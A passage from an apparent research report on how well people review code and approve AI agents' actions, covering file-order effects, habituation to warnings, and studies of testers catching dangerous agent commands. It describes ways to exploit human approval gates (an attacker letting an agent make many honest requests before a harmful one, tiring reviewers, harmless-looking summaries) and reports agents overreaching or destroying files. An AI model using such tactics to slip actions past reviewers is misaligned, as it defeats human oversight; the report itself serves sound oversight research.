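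Even if reviewers find defects at a steady hourly rate, they may miss more when they read faster. If two people review similar code, and one reads twice as fast but finds the same number of defects per hour, she catches only half the proportion of defects that the slower reader does. But people may read fastest where the code is simple and has few defects.

Finding defects can also slow a reviewer down, since writing them up takes time. Suppose two people read a 300-line change at 600 lines an hour, and one of them stops ten times to spend two minutes on a comment. She takes 50 minutes instead of 30, so the tool records her speed as 360 lines an hour. It then looks as if she found more because she read more slowly. (Favourable parole rulings, which took longer than refusals, caused a similar problem.)

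Faster reading probably doesn't explain why defect density fell with size at Cisco. According to Conley, the study found no clear relation between the amount of code and how fast people read it, except among a few reviewers who tended to be novices. But if neither lines per hour nor defects per hour changed with size, defects per line shouldn't have changed either, so at least one of these patterns must be weaker than it sounds. A few small reviews had especially high hourly rates, which may partly explain the discrepancy.

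To tell whether fast readers miss more defects, researchers need to know how many got past the review. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, came closer to measuring this, using two sets of 371 and 246 programs. The developers followed the Personal Software Process, in which they review their own work and log each defect with the stage at which they found it. A defect found in testing must have been missed in review, so researchers can use the log to calculate the share of defects that reviews caught, instead of the number found per line.

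Developers who reviewed their own code more slowly caught a larger share of its defects, even after adjusting for differences in ability. At 200 lines an hour or less, they caught more than half. This is better evidence than SmartBear's that hurrying makes reviewers miss defects, but the developers chose their own speed, and nobody could count defects that were never found. People who review their own code also know what it is meant to do, which an outsider has to work out.

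A change can be too large to review well even at a safe speed. At 200 lines an hour, a 1,000-line change takes five hours, and the reviewer can be less careful in the fifth hour than in the first.

An experiment could separate these effects. Researchers would plant known defects in a 1,000-line change, then give one group of reviewers the whole change and another group the same code split into ten 100-line changes. They would compare how many defects each group caught and how many harmless lines it flagged. Half of each group would get the same fixed time per line. If large changes are harder only because people rush them, the fixed-time reviewers in both groups should do equally well.

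### The first file and the last

Researchers have run this kind of experiment on file position, which is easier to test because they can move a file without changing its content. Most tools list a change's files alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top.

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) began with 219,476 pull requests (sets of changes submitted for review) from 138 Java projects on GitHub, a code-hosting site. Files further down a pull request's list of files received fewer comments. *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* (2022), a Shape of Code blog post about the same study, puts the drop at around 16% per file, so the fifth file would get about half as many comments as the first.

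Later files get fewer comments partly because of the kind of files they are. Test files, for example, tend to come late in the alphabet and attract fewer comments wherever they appear. Fregnan and colleagues adjusted for this, the number of lines added and deleted, and the number of people who commented. In their model, the odds that a file received any comment were still roughly a quarter lower for the last of five files than for the first. They also checked whether reviewers had made a point once near the top and asked the author to apply it further down, and found such a comment in only 8 of 100 pull requests.

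Comments are a rough measure of attention, though. Only about one pull request in eight received a comment from a person, and a reviewer may leave no comment on a file because she read it and found nothing wrong. Fregnan and colleagues therefore asked developers to review a change with two planted bugs, and analysed the results from 106 developers. The change had five Java files of 44 to 63 lines each, with one bug in the first file and the other in the last.

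One bug was a missed corner case. The documentation promised a discount to customers at levels 2 to 4, but the code left out level 2. The other was a missing "break" command, which made the program run on into the next instruction and double a shipping charge. The bugs appeared in random order, and nobody told the reviewers about them beforehand.

| Planted bug | Found in the first file | Found in the last file | Odds of finding it when last |
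|---|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) | 64% lower |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) | 31% lower, not significant |

The 64% refers to odds. The chance of finding the corner case fell by about two fifths, from 61% to 36%.

Fregnan and colleagues suggest that position mattered more for the corner case because it takes more effort to find. A reviewer has to compare the documentation with the code, whereas a missing break is a familiar pattern that people can spot without understanding the rest of the code. This explanation is plausible, and it would be worrying for approvals, where dangerous requests often look ordinary. But chance alone could easily produce a difference this large between the two bugs. The result for the missing break is compatible with no effect of position, and also with an effect as large as the one for the corner case.

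Each of the 106 reviewers had one bug to find in the first file and one in the last. They found 60 of the bugs in first files (57%) and 42 of those in last files (40%). Of the 50 reviewers who found exactly one bug, 34 found the one in the first file. If position made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur in fewer than 2% of such experiments.

One likely cause is that reviewers give the last file less attention. On average, the first file was visible on their screens for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Most reviewers were unaware of the effect. When the researchers asked afterwards, 73% denied that a file's position had influenced whether they found the corner case, and 76% said the same about the missing break.

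The whole change had fewer than 300 lines, well within SmartBear's limits, so keeping changes within those limits would not have prevented the effect. However, the experiment was small, covering one change and two bugs. Most of the 372 people who opened it did not finish, and the researchers also excluded those who spent less than ten minutes and left no remarks. Many of the least careful reviewers are therefore missing from the results.

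### From missed files to later bugs

If reviewers neglect the last files, those files should need more repairs later. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) tested this in *Does Order Matter?* with 756,814 files from 330,343 pull requests in 182 projects. The next pull request that touched the file contained a bug fix for 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of those in thirtieth.

That comparison mixes position with size, because only a pull request with at least 30 files has a thirtieth file. Across all files, the correlation between position and later fixes was just 0.02. The measure of fixes is also loose, because it counted any change whose description contained a word such as "fix", "error" or "fail". By that measure, more than half of all files had a later fix. Many of those fixes may have been unrelated to the earlier review, which would hide any real effect of position.

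The need for later fixes did not rise steadily with pull request size either. The share of files that later needed a fix was above 60% in pull requests with two or three files, 35% in those with ten, and above 59% in those with more than twenty. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small pull requests give reviewers too little context and very large ones give them too much to read. A dip this deep at ten files might equally come from a few projects with unusual habits. Either way, these data don't support a simple rule that smaller pull requests are safer.

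Reviewers leave more comments on larger changes, but not in proportion to their size. Each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that any given file received a comment by 8.7%, so the odds roughly halve between a two-file and a ten-file pull request. If comments are rare, the ten-file pull request has five times as many files but gets comments on only about 2.4 times as many.

The first files in a review may also get disproportionate attention in commercial software. *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (2023) examined reviews of IntelliJ IDEA, a large proprietary project. Rahman and colleagues cite it as confirming the pattern Fregnan and colleagues found on GitHub.

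Review comments on large changes also seem to be less useful. Bosu, Greiler and Bird (2015), in *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, classified 1.5 million review comments from five Microsoft projects by whether they were useful to the person who wrote the change. The more files a change had, the smaller the share of useful comments. Turzo and Bosu found that reviews were also less useful when a change added or modified more lines. Usefulness isn't measured per line, so dividing by more lines can't explain the decline, as it can for defect density. But a smaller share can still mean more useful comments in total, and useful comments aren't always about defects.

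### Size, speed and position in an approval queue

A long change can reduce the number of defects found per line in three ways. Reviewers may spread the same effort over more lines. They may read faster and notice less in each line. Or they may read the beginning carefully and pay less attention to the end.

Only the neglect of the end is a position effect. The other two causes would also lead to misses in an approval queue, but not especially near its end. A supervisor who gives every request 20 seconds will miss more in a 400-line script than in a one-line command, even if the script is the first request of the day. If she hurries because 60 requests are waiting, she will miss more throughout the queue.

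These studies mainly concern code that people wrote. An agent's code may have its defects in different places, which would change the relation between size and density again. (Whether people approve agents' pull requests more readily after months of working with them is a separate question.)

Of these studies, the five-file experiment most resembles a batch of requests, because the reviewers could see the whole list and move around in it. But a code reviewer gives one verdict on the entire change, so she can skim the last file without judging it separately. A supervisor has to approve or reject each request, even the 60th, which may make her look at it again unless the tool has a button that approves everything at once.

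## What happens when people approve an AI agent's actions one after another?

Researchers have only recently begun to test how well people judge an agent's requests. In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands overall, and a smaller share once they had answered 50 prompts. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it was announcing at the same time that an automatic check would replace most of Claude Code's permission prompts by default.

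### One dangerous command per session

A research vendor hired professional testers for what it described as a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a single permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

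The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The 95% interval runs from 11.6% to 15.8%, so chance is not the main reason to doubt this rate.

The automatic check, a second model that reviews actions before they run, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The check and the testers both stopped 137, the check alone stopped 800, and the testers alone stopped 6. That last number matters for anyone who hopes that a person will catch what software misses. Of the 116 commands that the check let through, testers refused about 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. With the testers as a second line of defence, the share of commands stopped would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%. (People who saw only the commands that the check had passed would have fewer prompts to answer, and might read them more carefully.)

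### A low start and a further fall

Testers caught the dangerous command about 17% of the time when they met it early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier prompts. That is a steep relative fall, but testers missed about 83% of the commands even early on. If everyone had kept to the early rate, testers would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143, and the extra 36 are only 4% of the 910 they missed.

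Even a lenient reviewer who reads a clearly dangerous command should nearly always refuse it. Catch rates this low therefore suggest that most testers did not read the command, did not understand it, or did not think it mattered in a test environment. Anthropic published no reading times, which could have helped separate these explanations.

The decline in the catch rate is less certain than its low starting point. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and Anthropic did not say whether it randomised the command's position. Suppose one tester in five reads every prompt and catches 85% of dangerous commands, while the others read nothing. The catch rate would then be 17%. If the careful readers work slowly and make up only one in 17 of the testers who reach a fiftieth prompt, the rate there would be 5%, even though nobody's behaviour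 had changed. The parole data had a similar weakness at late positions, because only unusual sessions lasted that long.

Anthropic also did not report how many testers were in each group. If every tester was in either the early group (17%) or the late group (5%), the late group must have had about 300 people, and the interval around 5% would run from roughly 3% to 8%. But many testers may have seen the command somewhere in between, which would make the late group smaller. If it had only 40 people, the interval would run from 1% to almost 17%.

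We also don't know how many harmless prompts the testers refused. Real users of Claude Code reject 3% of permission prompts, so we will suppose the testers began by refusing 3% of harmless ones. If they still refused 3% after 50 prompts, their sensitivity (d′) fell from about 0.9 to 0.2. If they refused only 0.5% by then, their d′ did not fall and they had just become more lenient. Even a d′ of about 0.9 is less than half the 2.12 of the fresh reviewer in the opening example.

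The setting probably lowered the catch rate. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment like the testers'. A developer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read requests before approving them. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful.

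Anthropic also has some evidence from real work. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. A model graded the harm. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, though, and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic recommends for high-stakes changes to production systems.

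Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agreed on his blog that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep them safe. He noted that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have passed the automatic check, and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about protecting agents from malicious instructions hidden in the content they read. Outside researchers have not repeated the experiment with the testers, but two other studies from the second half of 2026 measured how often people refuse requests they should refuse.

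### Why other studies found higher catch rates

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 unpaid volunteers to each approve or deny 12 actions, half of them malicious. Many of the malicious requests looked harmless by themselves. In one, the agent asked to send a report to an approved auditor, but it had filled the report with raw invoice data that the user wanted to keep private.

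In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The table includes only the 34 of these participants who had to approve every action, and only the 20 of Hossain and colleagues' volunteers who saw a conventional prompt.

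| Study | Requests that people should refuse | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 13.6% | not reported | unknown |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 |
| Yan | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% | 1.81 |

People in these two studies did three to four times as well as Anthropic's testers, although many of the bad requests were much less obvious. One likely reason is that bad requests were common, and people miss more of them when they are rare. The participants also had little to do except judge requests, whereas the testers had a coding task to finish. The sessions were also short, with 12 or 18 decisions rather than 50, so neither study contradicts a decline in long sessions.

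Yan's results also depend on what counts as a bad request. The agent's offer to call the airport and confirm a flight was outside the task, but 30 of the 34 participants allowed it, probably because they found it helpful. Participants refused 68% of the other requests that went too far.

Better information improved people's decisions, which suggests that inattention was not the only problem. Hossain and colleagues showed another group the user's original instructions and a short statement of what the action would do, linked to the steps behind it. That group caught 75.8% of malicious requests, with a false alarm rate of 14.2%. It was stricter than the group that saw the conventional prompt, and also better at telling good requests from bad (d′ of about 1.77, compared with 1.26). It also took twice as long, with a median of 33 seconds per decision instead of 16.

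Answering 8 fewer prompts in an 11-minute session did not make Yan's participants visibly more careful. In a second group, a model handled 8 harmless actions and passed the other 10 to the participants, including all 7 that went too far. These participants approved 46% of the 7, compared with 40% in the group that answered all 18 prompts. The difference could be chance, and people may relax when they know a model is checking.

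People can also miss problems while working hard. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 participants who oversaw agents, ran tests and inspected the results. They often failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they detected varied a lot. Such mistakes can be explained without tiredness or habit.

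### How repeated warnings lose attention

Habituation is a good explanation for why people miss commands that anyone could recognise. Psychologists have studied it using security warnings, which, like permission prompts, interrupt a task, look much the same each time and rarely lead to anything bad.

Habituation begins very early. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at warnings (*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*). Activity in the visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw the same warning, and dropped further with each repetition. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) call this weaker neural response to a repeated image "repetition suppression" in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*. If permission prompts have a similar effect, Anthropic's "early" testers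 may already have been used to them, particularly if they had worked with agents before.

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed this process over a five-day working week. Fifteen people viewed 260 images a day in a laboratory while a scanner and an eye tracker recorded their responses. The images included 40 different warnings, shown four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. Participants rated how serious each warning was. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the other half changed by adding a new colour, a symbol or movement.

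The researchers also included 20 new pictures each day, which helps to separate habituation from fatigue because a tired participant should respond less to new and old images alike. Responses to the repeated warnings weakened within each day and from one day to the next. Participants' eyes stopped at an average of 9.1 points on an image on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Their attention partly recovered overnight. In the eye-tracking estimates, the number of stops on a warning fell by about 0.76 over its four showings in a day and rose by 0.37 by the next morning, roughly half the drop.

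Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) concluded in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* that single-session experiments are a reasonable guide to how people habituate to warnings over a week. But people who look at a warning less closely do not always make worse decisions, and the participants in the brain scanner were not asked to approve anything.

Vance and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in ordinary life. Every weekday for three weeks, students downloaded and ranked three phone apps from an app store that the researchers secretly controlled. Before each download, a warning screen listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students never to install an app that requested any of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or selling their browsing data, and had quizzed them on the list. About 37% of the warnings included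 one of the four.

At the start, the 102 students who stayed in the experiment rejected 87% of these apps. After three weeks, those whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%. Each further warning lowered the odds of a rejection by about 2.7%, and the students saw about 71 warnings each. In the researchers' model, that many warnings lower the rejection rate from 89% to 54%.

Fatigue is an unlikely cause, because the students saw fewer than five warnings a day. They may have learned that risky apps did no harm, or lost interest in the instructions. But Vance and colleagues randomly gave some students warnings that kept changing in appearance. Those students had the same experience with the apps and the same reasons to lose interest, yet they still rejected 76% after three weeks, 21 points more than students whose warnings always looked the same. That difference is good evidence that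 students habituated to the look of the warning. The other 11 points of the decline, from 87% to 76%, could have any of these causes.

Vance and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Bravo-Lillo and others (2013) that was even closer to Anthropic's design. People saw the same message many times in quick succession before its content changed, and only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up, showing the message more often cut the share who noticed to a third of its earlier level. These results match Anthropic's 13.6% and its fall from 17% to 5%, partly by luck, since the tasks were different. The match still makes Anthropic's figures easier to believe, because these researchers had no automatic check to promote.

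### Habit or justified trust?

A reviewer may also read less because the agent has a good record. If she has checked 200 requests and found nothing wrong, she has reason to be less suspicious than on the first day. She may then catch a smaller share of the bad requests, even if she is using her time sensibly.

A clean record justifies less trust than it seems to. After 200 harmless requests in a row, the reviewer can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1.5% of requests are harmful, which is not far below one in 60. Even that assumes she knows all 200 were harmless. If she approves a harmful request without reading it and nothing visibly breaks, she will count that request as harmless and trust the agent more.

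Anthropic's usage figures cannot show which kind of trust its users have. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts a task, so they don't simply approve everything. But a plan gives people much more to disagree with than a single routine command does, and someone may reject a safe plan because she would like a different design. Judging the quality of either kind of decision would require knowing which plans and commands were bad.

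Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier approval rate of 93% for Claude Code's permission prompts. If the two figures are comparable, the share of prompts that users reject has more than halved, from 7% to 3%. But a trend in approvals doesn't show whether users have become less careful.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for the same kind of drift in code review. They studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents on GitHub in the first seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth. The rise was smaller between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so.

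The reviewers had not become more lenient in general. In January 2025, people in the same projects approved 31% of agents' pull requests and 38% of those written by humans. By June, they approved agents' work about 10 points more often, and their approval of human work had fallen to 29%. Agents' pull requests had not become shorter, either.

Reviewers also left 22% fewer comments on lines of code, with the average falling from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The people whose approvals rose most were generally those whose comments fell most. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign of habituation. They argue that a reviewer with justified trust would approve more often but inspect the code as thoroughly as before.

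That argument is weak, because an approval needs fewer comments than a request for changes. In their own figures, the share of reviews that did not end in approval fell from 72.1% to 57.6%. If those reviews had averaged 1.4 comments throughout and approvals had none, the overall average would have fallen from 1.01 to 0.81, which is nearly the whole decline. Some approvals do come with comments, so the rise in approvals explains less than that, but reviewers could have written fewer comments without reading any less.

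Yu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the date, since all the agents received updates during 2025. They found that experience predicted approval and the date did not. But the two increase together for every reviewer, and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, which is very little data for separating their effects. The time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but most of that time is probably waiting, so it is a poor measure of how long reviewers spent reading.

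Most importantly, nobody measured whether the agents' code had improved. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that if it had, the rise in approvals would be reasonable. Developers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent. The data fit habituation and justified trust about equally well. They also can't show what happens within one sitting, because the reviews were spread over months. Planting defects in the code at the beginning and end of the period would have been a much better test.

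Other evidence suggests that experienced users supervise differently rather than giving up. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports Anthropic's measurements of real use, indicating that these users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. Someone who lets routine commands through and steps in when the work goes wrong may be using her attention well, but it is again unknown whether she steps in at the right moments.

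Trust based on past experience doesn't protect reviewers from someone who exploits it. An attacker who can influence an agent could let it make 50 honest requests before a harmful one. The same document cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that tire reviewers with approval requests or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

### When people stop reviewing altogether

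Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. The true share who read carefully may be lower, since people tend to describe their own habits generously.

Their care also depends on the request. More than three quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. This is a sensible way to save effort and would protect them from many obvious dangers, but it works less well when a dangerous request looks ordinary or when a person has to read a request to tell that it is unexpected.

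Many users avoid the queue. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything.

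The 97% approval rate therefore comes only from prompts that people still see. Users who have turned off prompts for their most routine commands should see a larger share of unusual ones, so they might refuse more often. But users who still receive every prompt probably see many routine ones.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, in which agents damaged or leaked files or had flaws that would have let them do so. The user's review, or the lack of it, contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not give enough information for a proper decision; six cases involved both. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm was at least partly permanent.

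We can't use these reports to estimate how often reviewers fail, because people post about a deleted drive but seldom about a deletion they refused. But in most of these 105 cases the user had stopped deciding on individual requests, so long queues can do damage that a measurement of the catch rate would miss.

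## Do grouping, order and breaks change how well people decide?

Many developers who find permission prompts unbearable turn them off. Software could instead keep the prompts but hold them back and show them together, reorder them, add pauses, or let people answer many with one click. There is evidence on each of these choices, but most of it comes from phone notifications, hiring, court cases and marking rather than approvals.

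### Fewer interruptions

People receive more than 60 phone notifications a day on average, about the number of requests in the example queue. *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, 2019) tested whether grouping notifications helps. The researchers randomly assigned 237 people in India to one of four schedules for two weeks: an app on their phones delivered notifications as usual, once an hour, three times a day, or never. Everyone could still open an app to look for messages.

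People who received three batches of notifications a day unlocked their phones about 35% less often than a control group who received them as usual. They also reported less inattention (by 0.65 standard deviations), less stress (0.56) and higher productivity (0.58), although they worried more about missing something. Hourly batches made people feel less interrupted but had no other clear effect. People who received no notifications at all were more anxious than the control group and no more attentive.

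These effects are fairly large, but the evidence for them is not very strong. The researchers compared the groups on 28 measures without correcting for the number of comparisons, and left out 108 people who answered too few daily surveys. Almost every measure was self-reported. The team acknowledges in a later summary, *Batching Notifications Can Improve Attention, Well-Being, and Productivity*, that it collected no objective measures of learning, and the experiment did not require anyone to make a decision that could turn out right or wrong.

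The timing of interruptions matters as well as their number. Fitz and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment by Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) in which people did office tasks such as editing text. People felt more frustrated and under more time pressure when notifications arrived at random moments than when they worked undisturbed, but not when notifications came only between tasks. Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, found that people finished interrupted tasks faster and equally well, but with more stress. *For whom and under what circumstances does email message batching work?* calls the evidence on batching email mixed.

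These notification studies all measure how interruptions affect a person's main work or mood. They don't measure how well she handles the interruption itself, which is what matters for an approval. A developer interrupted in the middle of a difficult function may well click "approve" just to get rid of the prompt, and grouping would then improve her decisions as well as her work and mood. But a batch of 20 could also tempt her to rush. We can't tell from these studies which effect is larger.

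### Requests side by side

A batch lets the reviewer compare requests, and comparison can change a judgment because some facts are hard to evaluate on their own. Christopher Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked people what they would pay for a used music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more if it was the intact one ($24 versus $20), since few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot. People who saw both offered more for the bigger one ($27 versus $19).

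Psychologists call judging options one at a time separate evaluation, and judging them side by side joint evaluation. Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman (2016) applied the distinction to hiring in *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*. Evaluators chose candidates for a maths or a verbal task, knowing each candidate's sex and earlier score. Those who considered one candidate at a time were influenced by stereotypes about which sex is better at the task, while those who compared two candidates relied on the scores.

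Some facts about an agent's requests, like the number of entries in a dictionary, are hard to judge without a comparison. A request to delete 340 files may seem unremarkable until the reviewer sees that the agent's other deletions that day involved two or three files each. Comparison should help most when the danger lies in a quantity, such as the number of files or the amount of money, and the rest of the batch shows what is normal.

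But a reviewer has to decide whether each request is acceptable, not which one is best. If an agent has misunderstood its task, all six requests that touch a file may be wrong, and the least alarming will look good next to the others. People who see options together also overestimate how much the differences between them will matter later, which Hsee and Zhang (2004) called distinction bias. Comparing requests doesn't help with `python3 setup.py`, which looks much the same beside other commands as it does alone.

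Neither the dictionary experiment nor the hiring experiment involved searching for a rare harmful item, and neither measured a catch rate. The case for showing requests side by side therefore rests on a plausible mechanism.

### The pull of the previous decision

Even someone who reviews requests one at a time may judge each partly by the one before. *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) found that asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires leaned towards the opposite of their previous decision. The loan officers made their decisions in an experiment where their accuracy could be checked.

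In that experiment, bank loan officers in India each reviewed six real loan applications per session, in random order. The experimenters knew which loans had later been repaid, and they randomly varied how they paid the officers. Under the "flat" scheme, an officer earned 20 rupees for every approval, good or bad. Under the two stricter schemes, approving a bad loan earned the officer nothing or cost the officer money.

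The table shows how much less likely people were to make a positive decision (grant asylum, approve a loan or call a strike) if their previous decision had been positive.

| Decision-makers | Drop after a positive decision |
|---|---|
| All asylum judges | 0.5 percentage points |
| Moderate asylum judges, similar cases on the same day | 3.3 points |
| Umpires, for pitches in the same place | 1.5 points |
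| All loan officers, flat pay | 8 points |
| Moderate loan officers, flat pay | 23 points |
| Moderate loan officers, stricter pay | 5 points |

"Moderate" decision-makers neither approve nor reject nearly every case. For loan officers, this meant an approval rate between 30% and 70% in other sessions.

The 8-point drop hardly changed when Chen and colleagues controlled for each loan's true quality, so it reflected mistakes. They estimate that the order of the files changed 9% of decisions among moderate officers on flat pay. Officers who were older, more experienced or spent longer on a file were less affected.

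The researchers favor the gambler's fallacy as an explanation. An officer who has just approved a good loan expects a bad one next, although she knows the order is random. Another possibility is a contrast effect, in which a good application makes the next one look worse. The researchers can't rule this out, but the gambler's fallacy fits better because decisions depended on whether the previous loan was approved, not on how good that loan was. Quotas are an unlikely explanation, because the officers had none and their decisions did not affect real loans.

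False expectations do most damage when people can't tell good cases from bad. In signal detection theory, the best criterion is

c = ln(β) ÷ d′

where β is the odds that a request is harmless, multiplied by the cost of a wrong refusal relative to that of a missed harm. Suppose a reviewer has just refused a request and wrongly believes that the next one is therefore only half as likely to be harmful. This doubles β and raises her criterion by 0.69 ÷ d′. The fresh reviewer from the start of the report has a d′ of 2.12, so her criterion rises by about 0.33 and her catch rate falls from 80% to 70%.

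The loan officers approved 78% of good loans and 62% of bad ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.47. In someone this poor at telling good loans from bad, the same false belief would raise the criterion by almost 1.5 and cut the share of bad loans caught from 38% to 4%. Real officers reacted much less strongly, but the calculation does explain why effort helps even if the false belief remains, and why umpires were more than twice as likely to make this mistake with pitches near the edge of the strike zone.

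The gambler's fallacy probably has a small effect in most approval queues. Its effect was close to zero among asylum judges who nearly always decided the same way, and a supervisor who approves 97% of prompts is as one-sided as any of them. The fallacy should also make her expect a harmful request after a long run of harmless ones, which would work against habituation, but the low catch rates late in Anthropic's experiment suggest that habituation is stronger.

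Leaning away from the previous decision could be more dangerous when harmful requests come in succession. An agent that has misread "clean up old branches" may ask to delete one branch, be refused, and then ask to delete another. A supervisor who feels she has already caught the problem may let the second request through. The asylum judges leaned away from their previous decision three times as strongly when both applicants had the same nationality, so the effect may be especially strong for similar requests. This is a problem for designers, because similar requests also benefit most from comparison.

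### What shuffling can do

Changes in judgment can also build up along a queue, as they did for the code reviewers who found fewer bugs in the last file. *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias* (Pei, Wang and Li, 2023) is a much larger study, on university marking. It used records from Canvas, which by default shows graders their students' work in alphabetical order of surname. The main analysis covers about 10 million marks.

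Graders gave the 50th to 60th pieces of work they marked scores 0.2 standard deviations lower than the first ten. Their comments were also more negative and less polite. Marks fell similarly when graders jumped around the list so much that their order had little to do with surnames, so differences between students with different names don't explain the pattern. But these graders chose their own order, and some may have left difficult work until last.

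The best evidence that position in the queue matters comes from the roughly 5% of graders who work from Z to A. These graders give lower grades to students at the start of the alphabet, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Keeping up with the Joneses* (2024). It's hard to think of another reason why the disadvantage would move from the end of the alphabet to the start.

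The disadvantage is small. The same article reports that marking in surname order raises marks by 0.3 points out of 100 for students with initials A to E and lowers them by 0.3 points for those late in the alphabet. The paper's text gives effects of about 0.15 standard deviations, but its graph of the same result has a scale that ends at 0.02. The graph is more likely to be right. If marks fall steadily by 0.2 standard deviations over 60 places, the two groups' typical places in the queue would produce a gap of only about 0.04 standard deviations, because many queues are short and even students late in the alphabet are seldom sixtieth.

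Lower marks could mean that graders become stricter or that they get better at finding mistakes. Pei and colleagues argue that marking gets worse, because students whose work came late in the queue complained more often. However, they defined a piece's place in the queue by the last time its mark changed. If a grader corrected a mark after a complaint, that piece would move to the end of the queue, so complaints would appear to cluster there even if graders were equally accurate throughout.

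The researchers recommend a random order. This would stop the same students from losing marks every time, but it wouldn't make the grader more consistent, so whoever's work came fifty-fifth would still be at a disadvantage.

In an approval queue, the equivalent question is how many harmful requests get through. Suppose the chance of missing a harmful request rises steadily from 20% at the start of the queue to 40% at the end. If the agent does its riskiest work last, most harmful requests will come near the end, where the chance of a miss is close to 40%. A random order would lower the average chance to 30%, which is still higher than the 20% at the start.

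Rotation can help a little more if two people check every request. The table shows the chance that both miss a harmful request, assuming their mistakes are independent.

| Place in the first reviewer's queue | First reviewer misses it | Both miss it, same order | Both miss it, opposite orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 4% | 8% |
| Middle | 30% | 9% | 9% |
| Last | 40% | 16% | 8% |
| Average over all places | 30% | 9.3% | 8.7% |

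When two reviewers work through a queue in opposite orders, decisions no longer get worse at its end, but using opposite orders improves average decision quality by less than one percentage point. Almost all the benefit comes from having a second reviewer. Even the very large mammogram trial of reversed order could not have detected a gain this small.

Shuffling approval requests also has a drawback that shuffling essays for marking doesn't. A marker can understand each student's essay on its own, but a reviewer may understand a request to restart a server only after seeing the request that changed its settings. A random order would move some harmful requests away from the end of the queue but make others harder to recognise.

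### Rest

The largest study of breaks comes from Danish schools. Sievertsen, Gino and Piovesan (2016), in *Cognitive fatigue influences students' performance on standardized tests*, analysed about two million tests that children took on computers. Class timetables and computer availability determined the time of each test, so children tested late in the day were probably much like those tested early.

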